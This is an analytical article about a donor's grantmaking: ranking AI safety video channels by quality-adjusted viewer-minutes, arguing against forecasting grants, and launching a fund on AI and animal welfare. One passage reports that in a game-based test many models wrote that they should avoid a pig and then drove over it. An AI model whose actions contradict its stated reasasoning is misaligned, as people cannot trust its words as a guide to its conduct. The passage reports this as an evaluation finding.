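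Miles also had by far the highest audience weight, at 12. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch found 46 of the 50 at two social settings in San Francisco, which he conceded biased the sample towards people close to the field. Trazzi objected that Miles was simply the earliest AI safety YouTuber, and that having valuable people in his audience does not make his average viewer valuable. Trazzi is right about the survey. The three careers are better evidence because they are the sort of result a donor wants, but Abramovitch did not look for similar cases among other channels' viewers.

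### Trazzi's corrections

Abramovitch had estimated Trazzi's TikTok channel at 18 minutes per dollar, and Trazzi replied within a day that the figure should be 389. Part of the gap came from whether to count Trazzi's unpaid work before his grant. Trazzi counted only the four weeks since the grant began, at $2,000 a week, for a cost of $8,000. Abramovitch had used $24,000 and now thought it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting clips for thirteen weeks.

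Abramovitch argued that creators could otherwise "game" their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Unpaid time still has a cost, because creators could be doing something else and few will work unpaid forever. He had treated AI Species and the interview channel *Doom Debates* the same way, and it hurt them more. The rule is right for comparing channels, but its result is odd in Trazzi's case, because Abramovitch priced the work at a salary he had just called too high.

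Trazzi did not dispute the $26,000 figure. His main complaint was about the minutes watched, which Abramovitch had estimated from views after asking for data on the day he planned to publish. Trazzi counted 4.15 million minutes for the thirteen weeks, about ten times the estimate, which makes 160 minutes per dollar.

Trazzi had called the figures of 18 and 389 quality-adjusted, but they match the unadjusted minutes. With the cost and the minutes settled, the two men still disagreed about the quality weight. Abramovitch gave the TikTok channel an overall weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 to 16 QAVM per dollar. Trazzi gave it a weight of 1, which leaves the figure at 160 and makes his channel a good one.

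Fidelity contributed more to the difference in weights than audience did, though Abramovitch said most of the difference came from TikTok's poorer audience. He scored Trazzi's TikTok audience 2 and *Cognitive Revolution*'s 6, a threefold gap, but scored their fidelity 0.1 and 0.5, a fivefold gap. He thought clips of other people's interviews get a message across badly. Trazzi answered that most of his viewing time came from clips of one to four minutes, that 88% of his viewers were over 25, and that more than half lived in rich countries. Neel Nanda thought 0.1 might be reasonable for TikTok, but that 0.2 was far too low for Trazzi's YouTube interviews.

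Trazzi also found that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast with 17 million views for $500,000. That was the total for the institute's whole channel, including about 12 million views for three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million. Abramovitch replied that he had meant to cover the whole channel and that the institute had not answered him. But if the $500,000 paid only for the podcast, the podcast's score is far too high.

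### Whether later minutes count for less

Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, because a good video makes its most important points first. He added that short clips did poorly because the measure was minutes. Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's choice but "pretty sure" he would prefer 5-6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. He thought value grows slightly more slowly than minutes, but that treating the two as proportional was close enough.

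His own preference allows for a larger discount than that. If every minute were worth the same, an hour-long view would be worth 30 two-minute views. Someone who is indifferent between 5 million hour-long viewers and 100 million two-minute viewers values the hour at 20 short views, which makes each minute after the second worth about a third less than each of the first two. If 6 million hour-long viewers were needed instead, the discount would be nearly half. Kaufman's choice only requires the hour to be worth less than 25 short views, so a value between 20 and 25 would fit both men's preferences.

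Michael Dickens disagreed with Abramovitch much more. He thought a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first, and suggested using the logarithm of the minutes, which would make an hour of viewing worth only about six two-minute views. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Another commenter, Matt Brooks, thought hardly anyone acts on a single video of any length, and that a short one helps by leading the platform to recommend more videos on the subject.

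Spartz offered some evidence from advertising, where views of short clips earn 10 to 100 times less than views of long videos. That supports Abramovitch's position on clips. But Spartz's 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute one $4, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. Advertisers are buying attention for their own products, so ad revenue is only a rough guide to the value of a message about AI.

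Dickens also re-ranked the channels. The table gives views per dollar, viewer-minutes per dollar as a multiple of the average channel, and a combined score, the geometric mean of the two. The minutes column follows from his other figures, and all the figures predate Trazzi's corrections.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar (average = 1) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 | 1.55 |
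| AI Species | 35 | 2.4 | 1.52 |
| FLI podcast | 35 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| Trazzi on TikTok | 217 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi on YouTube) | 7 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

AI in Context and AI Species do well on every measure, so their strong showing is the most reliable result. Trazzi's TikTok channel ranks first on views per dollar by a factor of six but at or near the bottom on minutes per dollar, though his corrected minutes would raise it to about average. Rational Animations does badly on every measure because, as Abramovitch noted, it spent more than all the others combined.

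The host of *Doom Debates* objected that a young channel's value lies in the chance that it takes off. Abramovitch left future growth out of his estimates because every creator would claim their channel will grow, and he preferred to make small grants and expand the ones that work. His figures average over past spending, though he acknowledged that a donor should look at what additional money would achieve. They also leave out channels that failed. A donor who followed the ranking would mostly fund established creators rather than the newcomers Abramovitch usually backs.

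### Minutes and outcomes

A commenter called lilly compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a charity hands out. Nets matter only because they prevent malaria, and a viewer-minute matters only if it leads to something else, such as a donation or a career change. GiveWell can work from nets because trials have measured how much illness they prevent, but nobody has measured what a minute of AI safety video prevents. Abramovitch had already said in the comments that he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments, and that viewing time was an imperfect proxy for engagement.

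The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, had tried to measure whether its media work changed people's minds. According to its founder, surveys showed that 22% of people lastingly changed their view on whether AI is an existential risk after seeing it. He put the organization's output at 254 minutes per dollar, with readers spending one to two minutes on an article. These figures imply that changing one person's mind costs two to four cents, which is hard to believe. He said the reader numbers, which came mostly from circulation figures, might be too high.

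In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi kept the three quality weights but replaced minutes with the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His example was a video about emailing politicians by Siliconversations, a small channel. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group got about 18 times as many views but, Trazzi believed, led to far fewer emails. He also wanted to give extra credit for original work and for filling neglected gaps, and thought creators should mainly compete with others doing the same kind of work.

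An email is closer to an outcome than a minute of viewing, but emails are easy to send, and Trazzi's measure assigns no value to videos that don't call for any action from viewers. He recognized this problem, noting that a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years.

Abramovitch put $5,000 into a project to test the QAVM. According to Manifund, an economics student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 to hold eight watch parties with ten paid participants each and measure what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three raters would score material from about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring rules. A sample of 80 people in Berkeley could show whether the method works, but it is too small and too unlike the general public to determine how much weight each channel's audience deserves. The student asked for no pay, so by Abramovitch's own rule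 the project costs more than its budget.

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published results for AI in Context. Its first long video, on the *AI 2027* scenario, cost 11 cents per hour watched (about 545 minutes per dollar), including staff time. Its second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost 39 cents per hour (about 154 minutes per dollar). Dickens had warned in September that one hit was weak evidence about a channel's next video, and the second video cost three and a half times as much per hour as the first.

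80,000 Hours guessed that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. It thought the videos compared well with its other programmes even at the bottom of that range. A commenter on its review of 2023 to mid-2025 calculated that the whole organisation spent about $18 per hour of engagement in 2024. If the same range applies to an average hour of engagement, the second video cost between $1.17 and $117 per equivalent hour, so it could have been much cheaper or much more expensive than average. The charity said it had no final measure of impact yet and did not know how much good the videos were doing.

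### Why there is no public evaluator

Others had wanted a public evaluator too. Nottingham (2025) spent about 20 hours that May on the idea for *GiveWell for AI Safety* and asked whether Manifund could take on the job. A week before the video study came out, Trazzi's EA Forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) asked for public estimates, even rough ones, of what AI safety charities achieve. The replies give several reasons why hardly any exist.

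Dickens said the estimates would rest on invented inputs that readers would dispute and that could completely change the answer. He still thought people should make more of them, and mentioned models Nuño Sempere had built in 2021. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously been at GiveWell, said AI changes too fast for such estimates. A research area can go out of fashion within a few years, or an election can make a political group far less useful, while one study GiveWell relies on took eight years. She also thought there were few small and mid-sized donors to use the results, and that comparing AI safety with global health raises hard questions about the value of future people.

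Chen's reasons had more to do with people. Few are good at this kind of analysis, and in a small field it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows. Open Philanthropy and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy can show their analyses to their own donors, so publishing them brings little benefit and some risk. A Longview employee confirmed that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, but small donors do not see these estimates.

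The video study supports both Dickens's and Chen's points. Critics changed its inputs and got very different answers, and its authors spent days defending themselves to a creator they had ranked low. But the public argument also led to corrections of the minutes reported for Miles and Trazzi within a week, which might never have happened if the estimate had been private. Nanda suggested that evaluators state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under those assumptions. The adjustable weights in Abramovitch's spreadsheet are a small version of this.

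Abramovitch planned to cover podcasts, books, articles and open letters next. Together, he and Chen were spending about a quarter of one full-time job on the project, and Abramovitch said he would expect to be paid if he continued. In April 2026 a reader asked Chen whether Manifund had published anything. Chen pointed to the YouTube study, said there was nothing else in the pipeline, and added that grantmaking.ai was looking for people to do such analysis at scale.

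## 2026: against forecasting grants, for work on AI and animals

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Abramovitch argued that EA donors should stop funding forecasting. He is unusually good at it himself and would gain status if people thought it was useful. For about a year he was the top-ranked trader on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events and the price gives the crowd's estimate of the probability. He also made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, which uses real money.

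### A tool in search of a problem

Abramovitch thinks donors should start from a problem and pick whatever tool solves it. He thinks supporters of forecasting instead start from the tool and look for decisions it might improve, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts look for uses for a blockchain.

He puts EA spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well experts and skilled amateurs predict events, received tens of millions, and the forecasting website Metaculus gets millions a year. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions. Instead it went to platforms and tools, although commercial platforms were growing fast without charitable funding. He estimates that people now trade about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, but they use them to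 bet on basketball statistics and on how the bitcoin price will move in the next five minutes.

Abramovitch saw very few decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved, despite the money spent on forecasting and what he guesses are thousands of person-years. For comparison, he pointed to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI bills that had "passed or almost passed".

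A supporter might defend forecasting grants as hits-based giving, which means funding many long shots in the hope that a few large successes make up for the failures. Abramovitch replies that this approach also requires a funder to stop funding the bets that fail. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because it has become part of EA culture and is fun. He thinks moving a market from 57% to 53% is mainly a game, even though it feels like improving the world's knowledge.

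He had kept the post in his drafts for three years. In 2023 he criticised LTFF's grant to Manifold, but he also gave $9,000 to a student and top forecaster who wanted to estimate the effects of AI policies. On the project's Manifund page, *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, he wrote that forecasting already had "an order of magnitude too much funding". He made an exception because he objected mainly to "blind funding" of platforms, and this project was cheap and tied to real policy choices. He still worried that the project might put numbers on guesses to make them look credible. Two years later, when he gave $7,500 for videos about free speech in the UK, he was pleased to be supporting something "tractable and tangible" instead of forecasting research.

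### What forecasters said in reply

The first correction came from a staff member at the Swift Centre, which Abramovitch had listed among the groups that received millions. They said the centre had received nothing like that and earned most of its income from organisations that pay for forecasts. Abramovitch accepted this and said he had added up totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, so his $100 million figure is rough, though probably not wildly wrong. A commenter reported that Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, about 4.5% of what the funder counts as its AI safety spending that year. Coefficient Giving has since closed the fund. Abramovitch was glad, but still expects Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

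The man from the Swift Centre agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong places. But he said donors had never funded the part that matters, which is working with decision-makers. His group had advised AI companies and a British minister's team.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, gave the longest defence. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models, advised senior US national security officials, and helped government agencies with research, but he could share few details. His best public example was a tournament on existential risk, in which forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, this partly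 inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy's public write-up cites the tournament. He also admitted that forecasting's impact was "far from the dream" he had for it, and that experts and superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate records) had often underestimated AI progress.

Abramovitch answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their job depends on not believing it. That is a reason to discount Rosenberg's opinion, but anyone can check the benchmark example because it is public. The confidential cases are harder to credit, and influence alone does not show that the advice helped. One commenter called it ludicrous that superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% or less, and objected that FRI's advice might therefore have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg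 said that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

The economist Eva Vivalt gave an example that doesn't depend on trust. She uses forecasts of an experiment's results to decide how many participants it needs, and says she would never run an experiment without them. Abramovitch thought asking three smart people would give more useful information than asking a crowd. Vivalt replied that asking three people is itself forecasting, and that research on forecasting shows how to do it better. In her data, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and small adjustments cut what remained by another 60%, leaving about a sixth of the original error. Abramovitch later called her reply one of the two best he had received, though he doubted many researchers would take up the practice.

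Others defended forecasting as a way to find talent. One commenter listed top forecasters who had gone on to do well in AI safety, including Abramovitch himself and Peter Wildeford, who had recommended one of Abramovitch's 2023 grants. Abramovitch guessed that these people would have succeeded anyway. He conceded that forecasting is an "ok way to find talent", but said funders had rarely used it for that. Manifund did use it that way in his case. The announcement of his new fund that April cited his Manifold ranking as a reason to trust him with money.

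### Value for money, and a test for everyone else

In a later exchange, Abramovitch said he had never claimed that forecasting cannot be useful. He thinks it has not been useful enough for the money, and he doubts that more money would change that. This position is more modest than the title of his post and easier to defend.

A critic thought donors should instead pay to get forecasts to decision-makers. Abramovitch replied that people say something like this about almost any poor funding decision, and that very useful products such as chatbots spread quickly without help. The critic pointed to seat belts and vaccines, which did need help, and argued that more funding could be worthwhile even if the programme as a whole was a failure. Suppose the first $100 million had bought only $10 million of value, but another $10 million would buy $20 million more. Past results are evidence about the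 next dollar when it buys more of the same thing, so they count heavily against funding another platform. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts made for a particular decision-maker, which donors have hardly paid for and which Abramovitch himself paid for in 2023.

AI policy research would also have trouble meeting his demand for visible results. Rosenberg wanted people to compare FRI with think tanks, whose benefits are just as diffuse, and said most evaluations of think tanks had disappointed him. Abramovitch's own list is lenient toward policy work, since it counts a bill that almost passed and so changed no law. Another commenter noticed that the list includes no advance in technical AI safety, which received about three-quarters of his 2023 grants. If that bill counts as a result, so should a call for proposals that grew partly out of a forecasting tournament. Counting only final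 outcomes, such as lives saved, would exclude most policy research, along with interpretability and the viewer-minutes of his video study. Forecasting's cost could set it apart, but nobody in the discussion compared what $100 million had achieved in forecasting with what the same sum had achieved in think tanks.

### The Falcon Fund

Until 2026 Abramovitch mostly kept his two main causes apart, giving his own money to animals and Manifund's money to AI safety. In *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (24 April 2026), he and Austin Chen announced a fund that combines the two causes. They argue that AI safety funders mostly ignore what advanced AI will do to animals, while animal welfare funders plan as if the world in ten years will look much like today's. Neither group funds work on making a world transformed by AI go well for animals.

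They want to fund some specific projects, including a set of tests that measure whether AI models harm animals. They hope one or two of these tests will become standard and that companies will compete to score well on them. They also want to fund ready-made text on animals for the documents that set out how a model should behave. Anthropic's document is 84 pages long and, by their account, has one line about animals. Their other aims are a watchdog to monitor how factory farms use AI and more concern for animals among AI companies' staff. Outsiders can check progress on these aims, for example by seeing whether a company has adopted a test.

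Other people saw the gap too. *The State of the AIxAnimals Field*, which appeared the same month and asked readers to donate to the Falcon Fund, described a field with very little money and only one small organisation doing direct work. But some large funders had already started to support such work. Coefficient Giving, the Navigation Fund and the Stray Dog Institute backed *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, whose organisers expected to find enough strong projects to use about $500,000. The Falcon Fund wanted four times as much, $2 million, by 15 May. Its scope is wider, since it can back unusually good animal projects with no link to AI, and Abramovitch planned to seek people out instead of waiting for applications. Even so, the field may lack both money and people who can start projects.

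The fund makes early grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week. Manifund keeps 5% for overheads. Abramovitch takes no salary and publishes his reasons for each grant. A commenter who works in the field said that projects often wait 3 to 12 months for a decision. Abramovitch agreed that speed was crucial, because money now is worth more than money later and projects lose momentum while they wait. One grantee praised him for making unrestricted grants without "reporting theater". That saves a small charity time, but gives a donor who cares about measured results less evidence to judge by.

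He said in April that he would spend the next month writing, partly about how to fix EA's funding system. On 9 June he still had "so much intended writing on my plate" and little time for it. He does not seem to have published an essay on funding reform since.

### What the fund has raised and granted

Manifund gives no total for the money raised. The gifts that donors mention on the fund's page are small. One person sent $15,000 by another route, another offered about $10,000, and Chen and Ryan Kidd each gave a little. About a month after the launch, Chen reopened the page with a lower minimum, which suggests that the first appeal there had fallen short. Larger donors may have given privately, because they were asked in the announcement to email Abramovitch.

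The page lists one grant, of $20,000, made in the summer. This was below the fund's minimum, and Abramovitch explained that he didn't know how much money would come in. If he has published every grant as promised, the fund gave out 1% of its $2 million target in its first seven months.

The money went to Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and nonhuman welfare, to create "mid-training" data, which is text that a developer feeds to a model between its general training and the final stage that shapes its behaviour. Writers would produce stories and other examples in which an AI treats animals well and explains why, in the hope that the model would apply the same reasons in new situations. Abramovitch thinks animal advocates can explain those reasons better than AI companies' staff can. But he thought the grant was unlikely to have a large effect at this scale, and that later training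 might erase any effect it had. Constance Li, the head of Sentient Futures, commented that she had first asked for general funding, and Manifund's *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation* now describes the grant as general support for the group's residency programme.

Abramovitch wrote "N/A" under conflicts of interest. Jasmine Brazilek of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) then pointed out that CaML was part of the project too. When Abramovitch gave CaML $20,000 of Manifund's money in 2025, he disclosed that he sat on its board and had helped write the case for the grant. The 2026 money went to another organisation, so any conflict is indirect, but donors who rely on his published reasons would want to know about it.

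Brazilek also said that in HarvestBench, a game-based test, many models wrote that they should avoid a pig and then drove over it. Examples that teach a model to talk well about animals may therefore not change how it acts, so a useful test of the new data would have to measure the model's actions.

It is also hard to estimate how much good the fund could do per dollar. Abramovitch says a 2023 talk by the philosopher Bob Fischer cemented his belief that helping animals is far more cost-effective than helping people. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, was much less sure, estimating that a programme to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter could be anywhere from 1.7 millionths to 1.7 million times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The figure depends on how an animal's capacity for welfare grows with its number of neurons. Abramovitch is open to paying for research on this question, which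 might be a better use of the fund than its size suggests, because the findings would affect every animal grant he makes.

He does not consider the fund's work "(classical) AI safety", and he objects to AI safety people making decisions for other causes because he thinks they already have more than enough power in the movement. So the fund fills a gap outside AI safety, and its grants don't help show whether AI safety itself has too much money.

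### The Mechanize objection

The announcement listed Abramovitch's AI safety grants from 2023 and said he had nudged his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the company its first investment. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn to do people's jobs. Its launch statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, names Abramovitch among its investors and describes a market as large as all the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year.

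Michael Dickens objected to including Mechanize in an AI safety record because the company wants to build AI that replaces human labour and denies that misaligned AI is a serious concern. Abramovitch replied that he had not nudged Erdil, who was starting the company anyway. He had invested because he expected a good return, and his money had replaced part of another investor's. He would have left Mechanize off the list, but Chen had wanted it there. Abramovitch added that he had given about $450,000 to animal causes in the previous five months, and would have given less without the investment.

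Chen took responsibility for any errors. He had meant the story to show that Abramovitch spots talent, and now thought the real nudge had been persuading the founders not to set up as a non-profit. He considers Mechanize good or at least neutral, partly because he thinks most businesses benefit the world and partly because he likes the coding tools that such training makes possible.

*Manifund's Falcon Fund* also appeared on LessWrong, where a second critic quoted Mechanize's view that people should speed up the automation of all jobs. Abramovitch answered that Mechanize earns all its revenue from AI companies, so anyone who accepts investing in those companies should accept investing in Mechanize. The critic said he didn't invest in AI companies either and had turned down chances to do so.

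Dickens was right about the list. Abramovitch says in his defence that his money made no difference to Mechanize. If so, it did little harm, but it can't count as an achievement either. His advice against a non-profit may have mattered more, because a company can raise far more from investors. He now also works at Mechanize, and an employee's work is harder to replace than an investor's money. He believes his job there is "very important" for AI safety, but says he can't say much about it. Like Rosenberg, he is asking people to trust confidential work that he is paid to do.

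### Whether the Anthropic money will come

Early in 2026, many people in AI safety and EA began planning for large donations from Anthropic. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, and Forbes put each founder's share at about 1.8%. At that valuation, each pledge is worth about $5.5 billion, and all seven about $38 billion.

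In June a commenter asked for the best case against relying on this money. Another pointed out that charity leaders might keep quiet for fear of offending a future donor. In *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes* (Birnbaum, 2025), Abramovitch said he didn't need the Anthropic founders' money and would say what he thought. He knew of no legal mechanism that binds the founders, and he said that very few people who promise to give away a fortune actually do. In January, Fortune (2026) similarly reported critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires, have yet to follow through. Abramovitch added that the founders had distanced themselves from EA for years and that running the company was bound to change their views.

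Some evidence does suggest that Anthropic's founders will donate. Dario Amodei was an early signer of a pledge to give away 10% of his income, long before Anthropic existed. A commenter also found a blog post in which Amodei described giving GiveWell $10,000 when he was probably still a graduate student. Abramovitch called this a "slight update". He would find it more convincing if the founders together sold $1 billion of stock now and named the charities that would get the money.

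Since then the founders have removed one reason to hold on to their shares, though the change doesn't oblige them to give any away. Under the structure in Anthropic's October filing to go public, they can give away the pledged stock without losing their controlling vote, as Fortune (October 2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*.

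Abramovitch offered an even-odds bet that Amodei will give less than $1 billion before June 2027. The bet is narrower than his doubts about the founders, and the commenter had asked about all seven of them and a deadline of 2030. Abramovitch would win even if Amodei gave nothing until 2028 and then kept his pledge in full. A win would therefore be little evidence about whether the founders will eventually give, though it would matter to charities that plan to spend the money in 2027.

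The employees, some of whom he trusts much more, had an earlier chance to sell shares in February, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth. Even a small part of that would matter to the causes he cares about most. An advocate told Fortune (2026) in July that the farmed animal movement has historically had less to spend in a year than McDonald's makes in two weeks.
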